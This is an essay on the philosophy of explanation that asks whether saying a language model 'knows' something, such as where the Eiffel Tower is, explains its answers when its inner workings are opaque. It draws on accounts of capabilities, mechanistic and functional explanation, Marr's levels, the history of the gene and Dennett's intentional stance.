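# What attributing knowledge to language models explains when their workings are opaque

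## Capabilities, opacity and the statement that a model knows something

To attribute knowledge to a language model is to say that it knows something, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or how to add two numbers. People often say such things, usually as explanations. If an assistant such as ChatGPT correctly answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the natural explanation is that it knows where the tower is. This kind of explanation is informative when it is given about a person, but it is harder to say what it adds when it is given about a language model. Nobody can fully explain how a model gets from the question to the answer, and critics suspect that "it knows" only restates that the answer was right.

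A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with numerical weights on the connections between them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard account of how developers make one. Developers first split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the network computes the probability of every possible next token given the tokens before it, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}), and a training procedure adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. This stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers. The assistant still writes one token at a time,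 and each new token joins the input for the next.

### What is opaque about a language model

Developers write the training procedure but not what the network learns from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. The gap remains even with full access to a model. Anyone who has the weights can read them all and record every number the network computes before it outputs "Paris". But this record is an immense list of multiplications and additions, and reading it does not reveal why they produced "Paris" rather than "Rome".

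The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person may have about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowing how each part of the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and with particular data. People can have any of these without the others. In one of Creel's examples, cosmologists knew which function two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but uncovered errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results.

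Neural networks are an odd case on this scheme because they involve two algorithms: the learning algorithm, which engineers wrote and understand, and whatever procedure the network has learned. Creel grants that someone with the weights and the input could trace each unit's response, at least in a small network. They still would not know how the learned procedure produces the result, or how much each unit contributed to it. Tracing a single path also helps little, since the next input will take another. Creel sets aside the opacity that comes from a company keeping its system secret. Many commercial models are opaque in that way too, but publishing their weights would not remove the opacity at issue here.

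Experiments with very small networks show how much an investigator can learn by reading the weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had written number by number to play the video game Breakout. In one, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and two language models independently translated it back into Python programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. This is unsurprising, because the network was more or less written as a program. From networks that the team had trained in the ordinary way on three new games, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works.

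Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found a similar limit with trained networks that predict deaths among simulated patients. They planted a relationship in each network's training data, such as risk rising only when two laboratory values are both high. Working from the printed weights alone, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in one run out of three. With a calculating tool, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool supplied only the network's predictions and no weights. So Astra recovered the relation between inputs and outputs, which anyone can study from outside the network. That is less than knowing the algorithm, since different algorithms can compute the same function.

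Language models have billions of weights, and interpretability research has so far explained only parts of how they work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's parameters into components and charts how they influence one another, but it describes its explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete, because the charts alone are not enough to compute the model's output. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods give partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities people most want to understand. Opacity in this sense comes in degrees, and some of it may go away as research advances.

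### Capabilities, and what it is for a model to "try"

We can ask what a model is able to do without knowing how it works. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) approach this question through the philosophy of human abilities. Their starting point is that a single success proves little. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random, whatever the input. With enough luck, UNIFORM would print "Paris" in reply to the question about the Eiffel Tower, but nobody would credit it with an ability for that. A failure can be equally uninformative, because changing the prompt or the sampling method often raises a model's score without changing the model. Cognitive scientists call this the distinction between competence (what a system is able to do) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion).

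Reliable success is not quite enough either. A man might sort Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen every one of these vases before and memorised the labels. He can't detect forgeries, even though he can recognise these vases.

Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional analysis. A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions (a way of putting the question, a way of sampling the answer) under which, across the relevant questions, the model reliably succeeds at X if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. For convenience, they call the if-clause "trying", which doesn't require a will or an intention. They also offer a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when a tester changes the input in ways that matter to X, and stay the same when the changes don't matter to X.

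Their example is a user who asks a model for 23 + 34 and gets the answer 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer to 23 + 34 would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 24 replaced 23. In that case, "following the instruction" explains the answer better than "adding" does.

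Similar checks are easy to devise for the Eiffel Tower. "In which city would I find the Eiffel Tower?" should still get "Paris", and the same question about the Colosseum should get "Rome". A model that says "Paris" to every question about a French landmark will pass both checks but fail on Mont-Saint-Michel. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Louvre changes what is being asked but not the correct answer, just as 24 + 33 is still 57, so the informative substitutions are those that change the answer. Memorisation also plays a different part here than it does with the vases. A model that has memorised where the Eiffel Tower stands has the ability to say where it stands, as a person would. Memorisation would be faking only if the claim were broader, for instance that the model can work out a building's location from a description it has never seen.

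Harding and Sharadin acknowledge limits to the test. It cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves nothing to hold constant. Because models are opaque, behaviour alone may not settle which explanation of an output is best, in which case researchers have to look inside the model and intervene. If the conditional in the analysis is read as a bare if-then statement, it is also trivially true of a model that never tries. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. Most important here, the definition includes the word "explanation", so a capability claim is already more than a count of correct answers.

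### What there is to explain

"Why did the model get it right?" can be a request for several different things:

- One may want to know about this answer: why the model produced "Paris" here, to this prompt, when other tokens were available.
- One may want to know why correct answers persist across rewordings. "Paris" comes back when the question is in French, or when it asks which city to visit in order to climb the tower.
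- One may be asking about a success rate, for instance why a model answers 95 questions out of 100 about landmarks correctly and only 60 out of 100 about minor rivers.
- One may be asking about the errors. Harding and Sharadin recount a study of BERT, an early language model with high scores at judging whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Much of its success came from rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell on examples that researchers had built to defeat those rules.
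- Or one may want to know how the model acquired the ability. As Millière and Buckner remark, it is not so mysterious that a model can produce plausible chess moves if its training text contained thousands of games.

An account of a language model's ability can be useful for one purpose and useless for another. "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear close together in a vast number of training texts, which partly explains how a model became able to answer questions about the tower's location. This doesn't show whether one internal process or many unrelated ones produce the answers when the question is reworded. The statement "The model knows where the Eiffel Tower is" seems useful for a different purpose, since it doesn't explain the training but does lead us to expect the right answer to the next rewording.

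The attributions also differ. Knowing that something is so is a relation to a fact, and epistemologists disagree about what it requires beyond true belief. Knowing how is knowing the way to do something, such as swim or add up a column of figures, and a person may have this knowledge without being able to put it into words. To believe something is to take it to be true, rightly or wrongly, so a person can believe, but not know, that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon. To have the concept of a tower is to be able to tell towers from other things and to draw inferences about towers in many contexts. A capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense is closest to knowing how. It takes a further argument to conclude from such a capability that "the model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

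### Which system the statement is about

An attribution of knowledge also needs a subject, and "the model" is ambiguous. It may mean the network with its weights, or the assistant, which is the network together with the software and hidden instructions that turn next-token prediction into a conversation. It may also mean the assistant plus its tools, such as a search engine. If an assistant searches for the Eiffel Tower's location and then answers "Paris", its answer is not evidence that the weights store any information about the tower.

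In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that it is a mistake to say that a bare network knows facts about the world. Prompting it with "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is, in his view, really asking which words are likely to come next, and "Burundi" is a good answer. The network might be said to "know" which words follow which, but knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow those words is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing a fact about twinkling. He writes that the bare model "is not in the business of making judgements", and holds that it can contain knowledge only in the way an encyclopedia does.

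Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs. He thinks a plain question-answering system has none, because a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in response to evidence from the world. A system that regularly consulted outside sources and corrected itself would be a more plausible candidate. Assistants that search the web are now common, but a search adds text to one conversation and does not change the model's weights.

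Millière and Buckner reject the inference that because models learn by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all they do. They point out that posttraining optimises a model for other things too, and that a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does. Shanahan disagrees on the first point, since he regards a model after posttraining as still a model of the distribution of human text, slightly skewed. He concedes much of the second. He allows that training may well have produced internal mechanisms that nobody designed, but argues that those mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth without access to anything outside the text. His case therefore depends less on next-token prediction than on the condition that a believer must be able to check its beliefs against the world. Someone who rejects that condition could accept everything Shanahan says about training and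 still attribute beliefs to the bare network.

Capability claims are ambiguous in the same way, and a result from September 2026 shows how much a score can depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each state of the game and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The testers allowed different amounts of reasoning effort for these two scores, but the gap remains when effort is equal. At the maximum setting, Astra scored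 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness, and at the low setting it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that a benchmark never measures a model alone. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which, as the news site The Decoder explained, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize answered that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. It now reports two scores, one to compare models under the same minimal conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

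Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, from tokens to scores for the next token, and count everything around it as background conditions. On their view, a model has a capability if some set of conditions brings it out, so the 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can solve these games, and the 62.7% is a shortfall in performance. But they also hold that scaffolding can become complex enough to count as a change to the model, and they regard the boundary between model and background conditions as largely a matter of convention. Someone who draws that boundary more widely can say that two different systems took the test, and that "Astra knows how this game works" might be true of the system that keeps its earlier reasoning and false of the one that has only its notes.

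## When an attribution explains and when it only redescribes

Even when it is clear whether we mean a bare network or an assistant with its tools, saying that the system knows where the Eiffel Tower is may not explain why it answers "Paris". In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep, and he replies that it has a dormitive virtue, a power to cause sleep. He has told them only that opium makes people sleep. Similarly, when we say that a system answers correctly because it knows, we may be saying only that it answers correctly.

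### The objection as an argument

We can set out the objection like this:

1. To say that a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is means only that it reliably gives correct answers to questions about where the tower is.
2. What we want to explain is why the model reliably gives correct answers to those questions.
3. Restating a fact does not explain it.
4. So saying that the model knows where the tower is does not explain what we want to explain.

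The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the attribution explains has to reject a premise. The premise that restating a fact does not explain it is hard to deny. But "knows" may mean more than reliable success, for example that the model has some internal state that produces the correct answers. Or we may want to explain something narrower, such as why the model just produced "Paris".

Weiskopf (2020), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, reconstructs a related argument that a psychological capacity cannot be explained without describing the parts of the system that has it. The argument holds that an account that leaves out the parts can only be a redescription or a "how-possibly" model, a conjecture about what might produce the capacity, and that neither explains anything. Weiskopf agrees that redescriptions and many how-possibly models do not explain, but he denies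 that such an account must be one or the other. Both dangers are real for language models, since someone who tries to avoid redescription by insisting that "knows" means more than reliable success may just be guessing about what goes on inside.

### What even a thin explanation rules out

The philosopher David Lewis defends the doctor in *Causal Explanation*. He holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, meaning all the events that led up to it. The causal history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, along with whatever caused each of those, and so on. Nobody could state all of it. Since partial information is enough, an explanation can be very abstract or even negative. If a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, saying that the agent's presence was just a coincidence is informative because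 it rules out a plot.

Lewis then imagines that opium is inert, and that the merchants who sell it secretly give a real sleeping drug to anyone who takes it. The doctor's statement implies that this story is false, because it attributes the patient's sleep to something about the opium itself. So the statement contains some causal information, though less than we would like.

A language model could give the right location for the Eiffel Tower because an employee watches for questions about landmarks and types in the answers. Saying that the model knows where the tower is rules out this explanation. It also rules out a lucky guess, such as the random model UNIFORM might make, and the possibility that a user told the model to print "Paris" whatever the question.

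But Lewis answers a different question from the one Molière's examiners asked. They wanted to know why opium makes people sleep, and he explains why one patient fell asleep on one occasion. The general fact that opium causes sleep is different from the fact that this patient fell asleep, so citing it is not mere repetition. In the same way, a standing ability to answer questions about the tower is more than a single correct answer. Lewis's defence therefore works for the single answer but does not meet the objection about reliable success. It also gives little support to attributing knowledge in particular, because "Something in the weights produced the answer" rules out the employee and the lucky guess equally well without mentioning knowledge.

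### Properties that guarantee a cause

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give a different reason why a high-level statement can explain a single event. In one of their examples, someone boils water in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass, but we explain the crack by the temperature of the water, because at that temperature some molecules or other were almost certain to strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures that suitable electrical events take place without being one of them.

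On this view, a model's knowing where the Eiffel Tower is ensures that some computation or other will lead to "Paris", though the computation may be different when the question is in French or is about climbing the tower. A complete record of one run would show every multiplication that led to "Paris" that time, but not that the answer would have been the same if the multiplications had been different.

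We can measure the temperature of water without breaking any flasks. But if "knows where the tower is" just means "is in some state that produces correct answers about where the tower is", then the state ensures correct answers by definition, just as the dormitive virtue ensures sleep. In a related criticism, Bliss and Fernandez (2023) argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that Jackson and Pettit's framework covers only a limited range of explanations, because it overlooks the difference between higher-level and higher-order properties. Philosophers usually say that a higher-level property, such as temperature, belongs to a whole made of smaller parts, while a higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Bliss and Fernandez think the framework works for higher-level properties, but knowledge defined by the answers it produces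 looks higher-order. A defender therefore needs some way to identify the knowledge other than by the answers.

### What would have been different

James Woodward's account of explanation sets a stricter standard. On his view, an explanation shows how an outcome would have changed if certain factors had been different. In a simple case it has the form Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), where Y is the outcome, the Xs are the factors and g is a rule connecting them. The rule doesn't have to be a law of nature and may have exceptions, but it must still hold when someone intervenes to change the Xs. A barometer falls as a storm approaches, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

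The dormitive virtue does badly by this standard, because nobody can work out from the doctor's statement what change to the opium would remove its effect. Someone who knows that morphine is the main cause of the sleep can predict that removing it would take away most of the opium's power.

Attributing knowledge does somewhat better. If the model knows where famous buildings are, changing the building in the question from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum should change the city it names from Paris to Rome. But someone who had only tabulated the model's past answers might predict this too, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains why such predictions are not enough to explain the behaviour. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. An experimenter could test which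 rule holds by showing it a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. The surviving rule would still only describe the network's behaviour, because it would not identify anything inside the network that produces the behaviour or that we could change.

Budding reports that Meng and colleagues found where a model represented a fact and edited it. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model's walking directions to the tower went past the Brandenburg Gate. This is what we would expect if the model had a belief about where the tower is, because anyone who thought it was in Berlin would expect to pass Berlin landmarks on the way. If the model had only stored the phrase "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", we would expect the edit to change that phrase and little else. Attributing a belief to the model therefore lets us predict which answers should change together after an edit, but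 not where in the network to make the edit.

This gap may not be serious, because explaining something does not require being able to control it. Astrophysicists can explain the disc of gas around a black hole, to use Weiskopf's example, although they can do nothing to it. He distinguishes the power to manipulate a system from the power to answer questions about what would have happened, and thinks that more of either makes a model more explanatory. He also notes that even a merely descriptive model can be used to answer some of these questions. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how electrical conductance in a nerve cell varies with voltage, and they predict how the cell's signals would change in a range of conditions, but they don't predict the effects of many interventions on the cell's workings. Explanatory power therefore comes in degrees, and an attribution that supports a few "what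 if" answers is slightly explanatory.

### Analysing a capacity instead of naming it

Robert Cummins addresses the general question that Lewis avoided. According to Weiskopf, Cummins explains a capacity by analysing it into "less problematic dispositions", organised so that exercising them together amounts to exercising the capacity. Cummins calls this functional analysis. One of his examples is an afterimage, the patch of colour that lingers after someone looks at a bright light. If the person sees the patch against a wall and walks towards the wall, the patch seems to shrink. Cummins analyses this into the simpler abilities to tell whether an object is visually present, register the size of its image on the retina, judge how far away it is, and compute its apparent size from the retinal size and the distance. The patch stays the same size on the retina as the wall gets closer, so the computed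 size decreases.

Naming a capacity does not analyze it, so "The model can answer questions about the Eiffel Tower because it knows where the tower is" only relabels the capacity. An analysis would break the capacity into steps, such as identifying which building the question is about, even when the question calls it "Gustave Eiffel's most famous work", working out that the question asks for a city and not a country or a street, retrieving the city associated with that building, and putting the answer into the language and form the user wants.

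Cummins requires us to justify attributing each of these simpler capacities independently of the analysis. If we explain a child's ability to divide by saying that the child copies numbers, multiplies and subtracts, we need separate evidence that the child can do those things. For the model, we could check whether it can identify the tower from an indirect description when the question is about the tower's height, and whether it can tell requests for cities from requests for countries when the building is unfamiliar. The retrieval step is the weak point because "it retrieves the city associated with the building" means nearly the same as "it knows where the building is", so it repeats the problem of the dormitive virtue for a narrower capacity. The analysis is still progress if that narrower capacity is easier to investigate, but the investigation still has to be done.

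An analysis can also be wrong even if all its predictions are correct. Cummins discusses grammars that correctly predict which sentences a speaker will accept. Such a grammar explains the speaker's ability only if the speaker's mind instantiates it. Likewise, the four steps above are a how-possibly model until there is evidence that the language model goes through something like them, rather than straight from certain combinations of words to "Paris".

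### Is a functional analysis only a sketch of a mechanism?

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver think a functional analysis is incomplete until it becomes a mechanistic explanation, which describes a system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. A physiologist, for example, explains the heartbeat by the position and movement of valves and ventricles. In a blog post announcing their paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini called functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they leave out the parts. Such sketches of a mechanism often use filler terms, such as "process" or "regulate", for things nobody can describe yet. On this view, "knows" is also a filler term, and we can't say what it explains until researchers can replace it with a description of components.

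The philosopher Sergio Daniel Barberis separates two beliefs about psychology that Piccinini and Craver argue against. Distinctness is the belief that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are different kinds of explanation, and Autonomy is the belief that they are independent of each other. Piccinini and Craver hold that the two could be autonomous only if they were distinct, so they argue against Distinctness in order to refute Autonomy.

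Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs their reasoning. Whatever happens in a system happens to some object, and events and objects depend on each other, so an account that mentions only the events leaves out something the behaviour depends on. Critics accept this dependence but deny that we have to describe both together. They point to an experiment, published in 1969, in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them a test number and asked whether it had been on the list. People took equally long to answer whether or not it had been there. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they should have been faster, on average, when there was one. Sternberg concluded that they unconsciously check the whole list before answering. This seems to explain the response times without any description of which part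 of the brain does the checking.

Rumana concedes this case but thinks Piccinini and Craver are right about others. Sternberg's question is contrastive. It asks why people would take this long rather than longer when the number is not on the list, and only a few facts bear on that contrast. A full explanation of one event must include everything that made a difference to it, including the objects involved. General explanations can also leave out the objects, because different objects may do the same job in different individuals. In the Eiffel Tower example, an account of stages might be enough to explain why a model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome", or why models with very different architectures all answer "Paris". It could not fully explain how one particular network came to print "Paris" on one occasion.

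Rumana also thinks that functional analysis includes a task, which mechanistic explanation lacks. She leaves open whether a task is just whatever a mechanism does. If tasks exist independently of mechanisms, the two kinds of explanation are distinct after all. The model's answer gives this view some support, because "Paris" is correct because of where the tower is, not because of anything in the network. A description of the network alone could explain why it printed "Paris", but an explanation of why it got the answer right must also include the tower's location.

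Weiskopf gives the fullest case for saying that psychological explanations can be complete as they are. He looks at models of how people sort things into categories. In one, ALCOVE, a person stores every remembered example and compares new items with all of them. In another, SUSTAIN, the person also stores averaged summaries of similar examples. The two models make different predictions about behaviour, and psychologists choose between them largely by behavioural experiments. Both models include attentional gates, which make some features (colour, say) count for more than others. There may be no place in the brain that is an attentional gate, but Weiskopf thinks this doesn't matter, because experimenters can detect the gate's effects in several independent ways, and can strengthen or disrupt them by offering rewards or adding distractions. These are Craver's own tests for a real part. According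 to Weiskopf, adding anatomical detail would not complete such a model, because the model is not about anatomy.

Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, likewise argues that psychological explanations can have force even when nothing is known about the underlying neurology. But the blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* points out that this independence leaves it unclear how far psychological and neural models can differ in what they imply about causes, and what to do when they conflict.

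Weiskopf seems to have the stronger argument about general explanations, since Sternberg learned something about how people search their memories. But Weiskopf defends cognitive models with a good deal of structure, such as ALCOVE, and the statement that a language model knows where the tower is has none. Piccinini and Craver would count that statement as a sketch at best, and Weiskopf would want to see the representations and processes that make up the ability. If somebody supplied these, opacity would not be a reason to reject the resulting explanation, because the human brain is also opaque.

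### Marr's three levels

Researchers who study language models often put this dispute in terms from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level covers what physically carries those procedures out. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may do so by representing numbers in decimal form and carrying digits from right to left, using cogs or a chip. Someone could understand the cogs without realizing that the machine adds, or know that it adds without knowing how.

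Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies this scheme to language models. Kelly thinks two of the levels are well understood. At the computational level the models predict the next token, and at the implementation level they multiply matrices on parallel hardware. An account of the algorithmic level is missing. People who call a language model a pattern-matching engine have described its training objective, not the system that training produced. Kelly compares this to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why the river runs where it does.

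Kelly finds the same gap in three current accounts of what language models are. The engineering account, which treats a model as a statistical model of sequences, predicts many of its weaknesses, such as poor results on rare tasks, but does not account for the internal structures that researchers keep finding. Interpretability researchers describe those structures in detail. In GPT-2 Small, for example, they traced the handling of one grammatical construction to 26 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that play seven kinds of role. But a list of such circuits does not explain the whole system. Cognitive scientists and philosophers who describe models as something like reasoners try to characterise the whole, but have difficulty explaining why performance collapses when the surface features of a task change. Kelly proposes that models are systems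 of "representational compression", though he says he is specifying what a theory must explain, not supplying the theory.

Other researchers worry less about finding the correct level. Kelly mentions Ku and colleagues (2025), who use all three levels as a toolkit for organising experiments. The computational level may also be less clear than Kelly thinks, since posttraining serves aims besides predicting text and one network may solve several problems that we can describe separately. "It says which city a building is in" and "it predicts the next token" describe two such problems, and neither description includes a procedure. So a critic who replaces "it knows where the tower is" with "it only predicts the next word" has not come any closer to explaining how the model works. Both statements belong to Marr's computational level, unless someone adds a claim about the representations behind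 the answers.

### The gene before anyone knew its chemistry

Biologists used the gene in explanations for half a century before they knew what genes were made of. In 1900 three botanists drew attention to Gregor Mendel's forgotten experiments on peas. In 1909 Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" and deliberately left open what a gene was. The evidence that genes are made of DNA came in the 1940s and early 1950s, and James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

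Mendel crossed peas that always gave round seeds with peas that always gave wrinkled ones. The first generation of seeds were all round. When he let the plants that grew from them fertilise themselves, about a quarter of the next generation were wrinkled. Suppose each plant has two copies of a gene for seed shape and passes on one of them at random, and that a single "round" copy is enough to make a seed round. The first-generation plants then have one copy of each kind. Each of their seeds gets two "wrinkled" copies with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, which is about the proportion Mendel saw.

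Saying only that peas have a hereditary tendency to produce some wrinkled seeds would have redescribed the observation, as a dormitive virtue does. Positing a gene was different because it implied results beyond the observation that suggested it. If a breeder crosses one of the first-generation plants with a wrinkled-seeded plant, half of the resulting seeds should be wrinkled, and they are. The main rival idea, that the parents' characters blend like paint, gave no reason to expect fully wrinkled seeds to return after a generation without any.

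In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used the inheritance of traits in fruit flies to work out the order of several genes along a chromosome. The farther apart two genes lie on a chromosome, the more often they are separated in the offspring. If A and B separate in 5% of offspring and B and C in 3%, then A and C should separate in about 8% if B lies between them, or about 2% if C lies between A and B. Biologists could also intervene on genes. In 1927 Hermann Muller reported that X-rays produced new mutations in flies, and the flies passed these on in the patterns the theory predicted.

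These predictions depend on how many copies of a gene there are, how parents pass them on and the order in which genes lie, so making them required no chemistry. Any material that behaved this way would have given the same results. Thomas Hunt Morgan, in whose laboratory Sturtevant worked, said in his 1934 Nobel lecture that for such experiments it made no difference whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

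Chemistry mattered for other questions, such as how a gene copies itself, which nobody could explain before 1953. The 1913 concept of the gene was also partly wrong. Geneticists had thought of genes as beads on a string that separate from one another but never break, until Seymour Benzer showed in the 1950s that recombination can happen inside a gene. The concept still succeeded because it had enough structure for an experiment to contradict it. Not every unseen cause proposed in that period did as well. The embryologist Hans Driesch explained the development of embryos by a non-physical agency he called entelechy, but he could not derive from it anything like Sturtevant's percentages.

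### Four questions for any attribution

We can therefore judge an attribution of knowledge before anyone has found out how the model works, by asking four questions about it.

1. Does the attribution imply anything beyond the behaviour that prompted it? If "the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is" means only that the model has answered correctly so far, it implies nothing more. It does if it also means that the answers have a causal common factor, one internal component or process that they all depend on.

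2. Does it let us predict new cases? Someone who attributes knowledge of the tower's location should expect correct answers to questions nobody has asked yet, such as which river is closest to the tower or whether a person in Lyon would have to travel north to reach it. The second of these also requires knowing where Lyon is, so a failure would not settle the matter. For interpretationists, who hold that having a belief is a matter of behaving in ways that the attribution explains well, success in cases like these is most of what there is to having one.

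3. Can we work out from it what an intervention would change? If one stored fact lies behind many answers, then editing it should change the directions to the tower along with the name of the city, and leave the location of the Colosseum alone. An attribution that is compatible with every possible result of such an edit has no more content than the dormitive virtue.

4. Does it explain the behaviour better than its rivals do? A model might say "Paris" because a search tool supplied the answer, because it says "Paris" for every French landmark, or because it has stored one common phrase. Each of these hypotheses leads us to expect different mistakes. If the answer came from a search tool, for instance, the model should fail once someone disconnects the tool. If the model makes none of these mistakes, the claim that it knows has gained some support, at least until someone thinks of a better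 rival.

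## Explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs, without looking inside

Suppose a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower make most sense if it believes that the tower is in Paris. Interpretationist philosophers conclude that the model has this belief, because they take having a belief to be behaving in ways that are best explained by attributing it. Other philosophers think of a belief as a hidden state inside the system that causes its behaviour, as an infection causes a fever. For them, the answers are only evidence of the belief and may mislead.

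Suppose we say that a language model answered "Paris" because it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If a belief is a hidden state, this explanation names a cause, and someone has to show that the cause exists. No hidden cause is needed if having the belief just means behaving in a certain pattern, but then it is less obvious how the belief explains the answer, which is itself part of that pattern.

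### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits, but a decent player can predict that it will save a threatened queen. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs.

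Dennett's view excludes attributions of belief that add nothing to our predictions, so it doesn't grant beliefs as freely as it may seem to. For example, we could say that a lectern stands still because it wants to be at the centre of the lecture hall and believes that it already is. Dennett's answer was that this doesn't help us predict the lectern any better than we already could.

He also thought that someone who used only physics would miss something. For example, a human who overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to pick up some wine on his way home can predict that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. A Martian who used only physics could also predict this by calculating the path of every particle, but wouldn't see that the bottle would still have arrived if the husband had taken another road or gone to another shop.

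In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that such a pattern is real if it gives us a shorter way to describe the data than listing every item. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular stripes with nine dots the wrong colour, we can describe the stripes briefly and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate each exception, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so all nine take 90 bits. If the dots are random, no description is likely to save much. Dennett accepted that two people might describe the same data by different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

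Saying that a language model "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" summarises a very long list of questions and the model's answers, and the summary can hold even if a few of those answers are wrong. But it begins to explain the model's behaviour only when it also fits answers to new questions.

### The two black boxes

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, uses a fable to argue that even a full physical account would not make talk of beliefs unnecessary. A wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing button *a* makes the red light flash, and pressing button *b* makes the green light flash. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends 10,000 bits from A to B, in a different sequence every time. Each box contains an ordinary computer running a huge program. The scientists can trace every step by which a particular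 sequence turns on a particular light, but they can't tell which light a new sequence will turn on without running B's program. If they alter a single bit of a sequence from A, the amber light nearly always flashes.

The scientists have a complete causal account of each case but don't know what the red sequences have in common. The two programmers who made the boxes eventually tell them. Each had spent years filling a database with facts about the world and writing software to derive further facts from them. When someone presses *a*, box A picks a sentence that is true according to its database and sends it in English, encoded as bits in the standard way. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. Red means true, green means false, and amber means the sequence isn't a proper English sentence.

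Now anyone can produce a red sequence by encoding "Houses are bigger than peanuts", or a green one by encoding "New York is the capital of Spain". The scientists had also noticed that button *a* turned on the green light about once in a billion trials. This makes sense too, because two databases compiled by different people will disagree about something.

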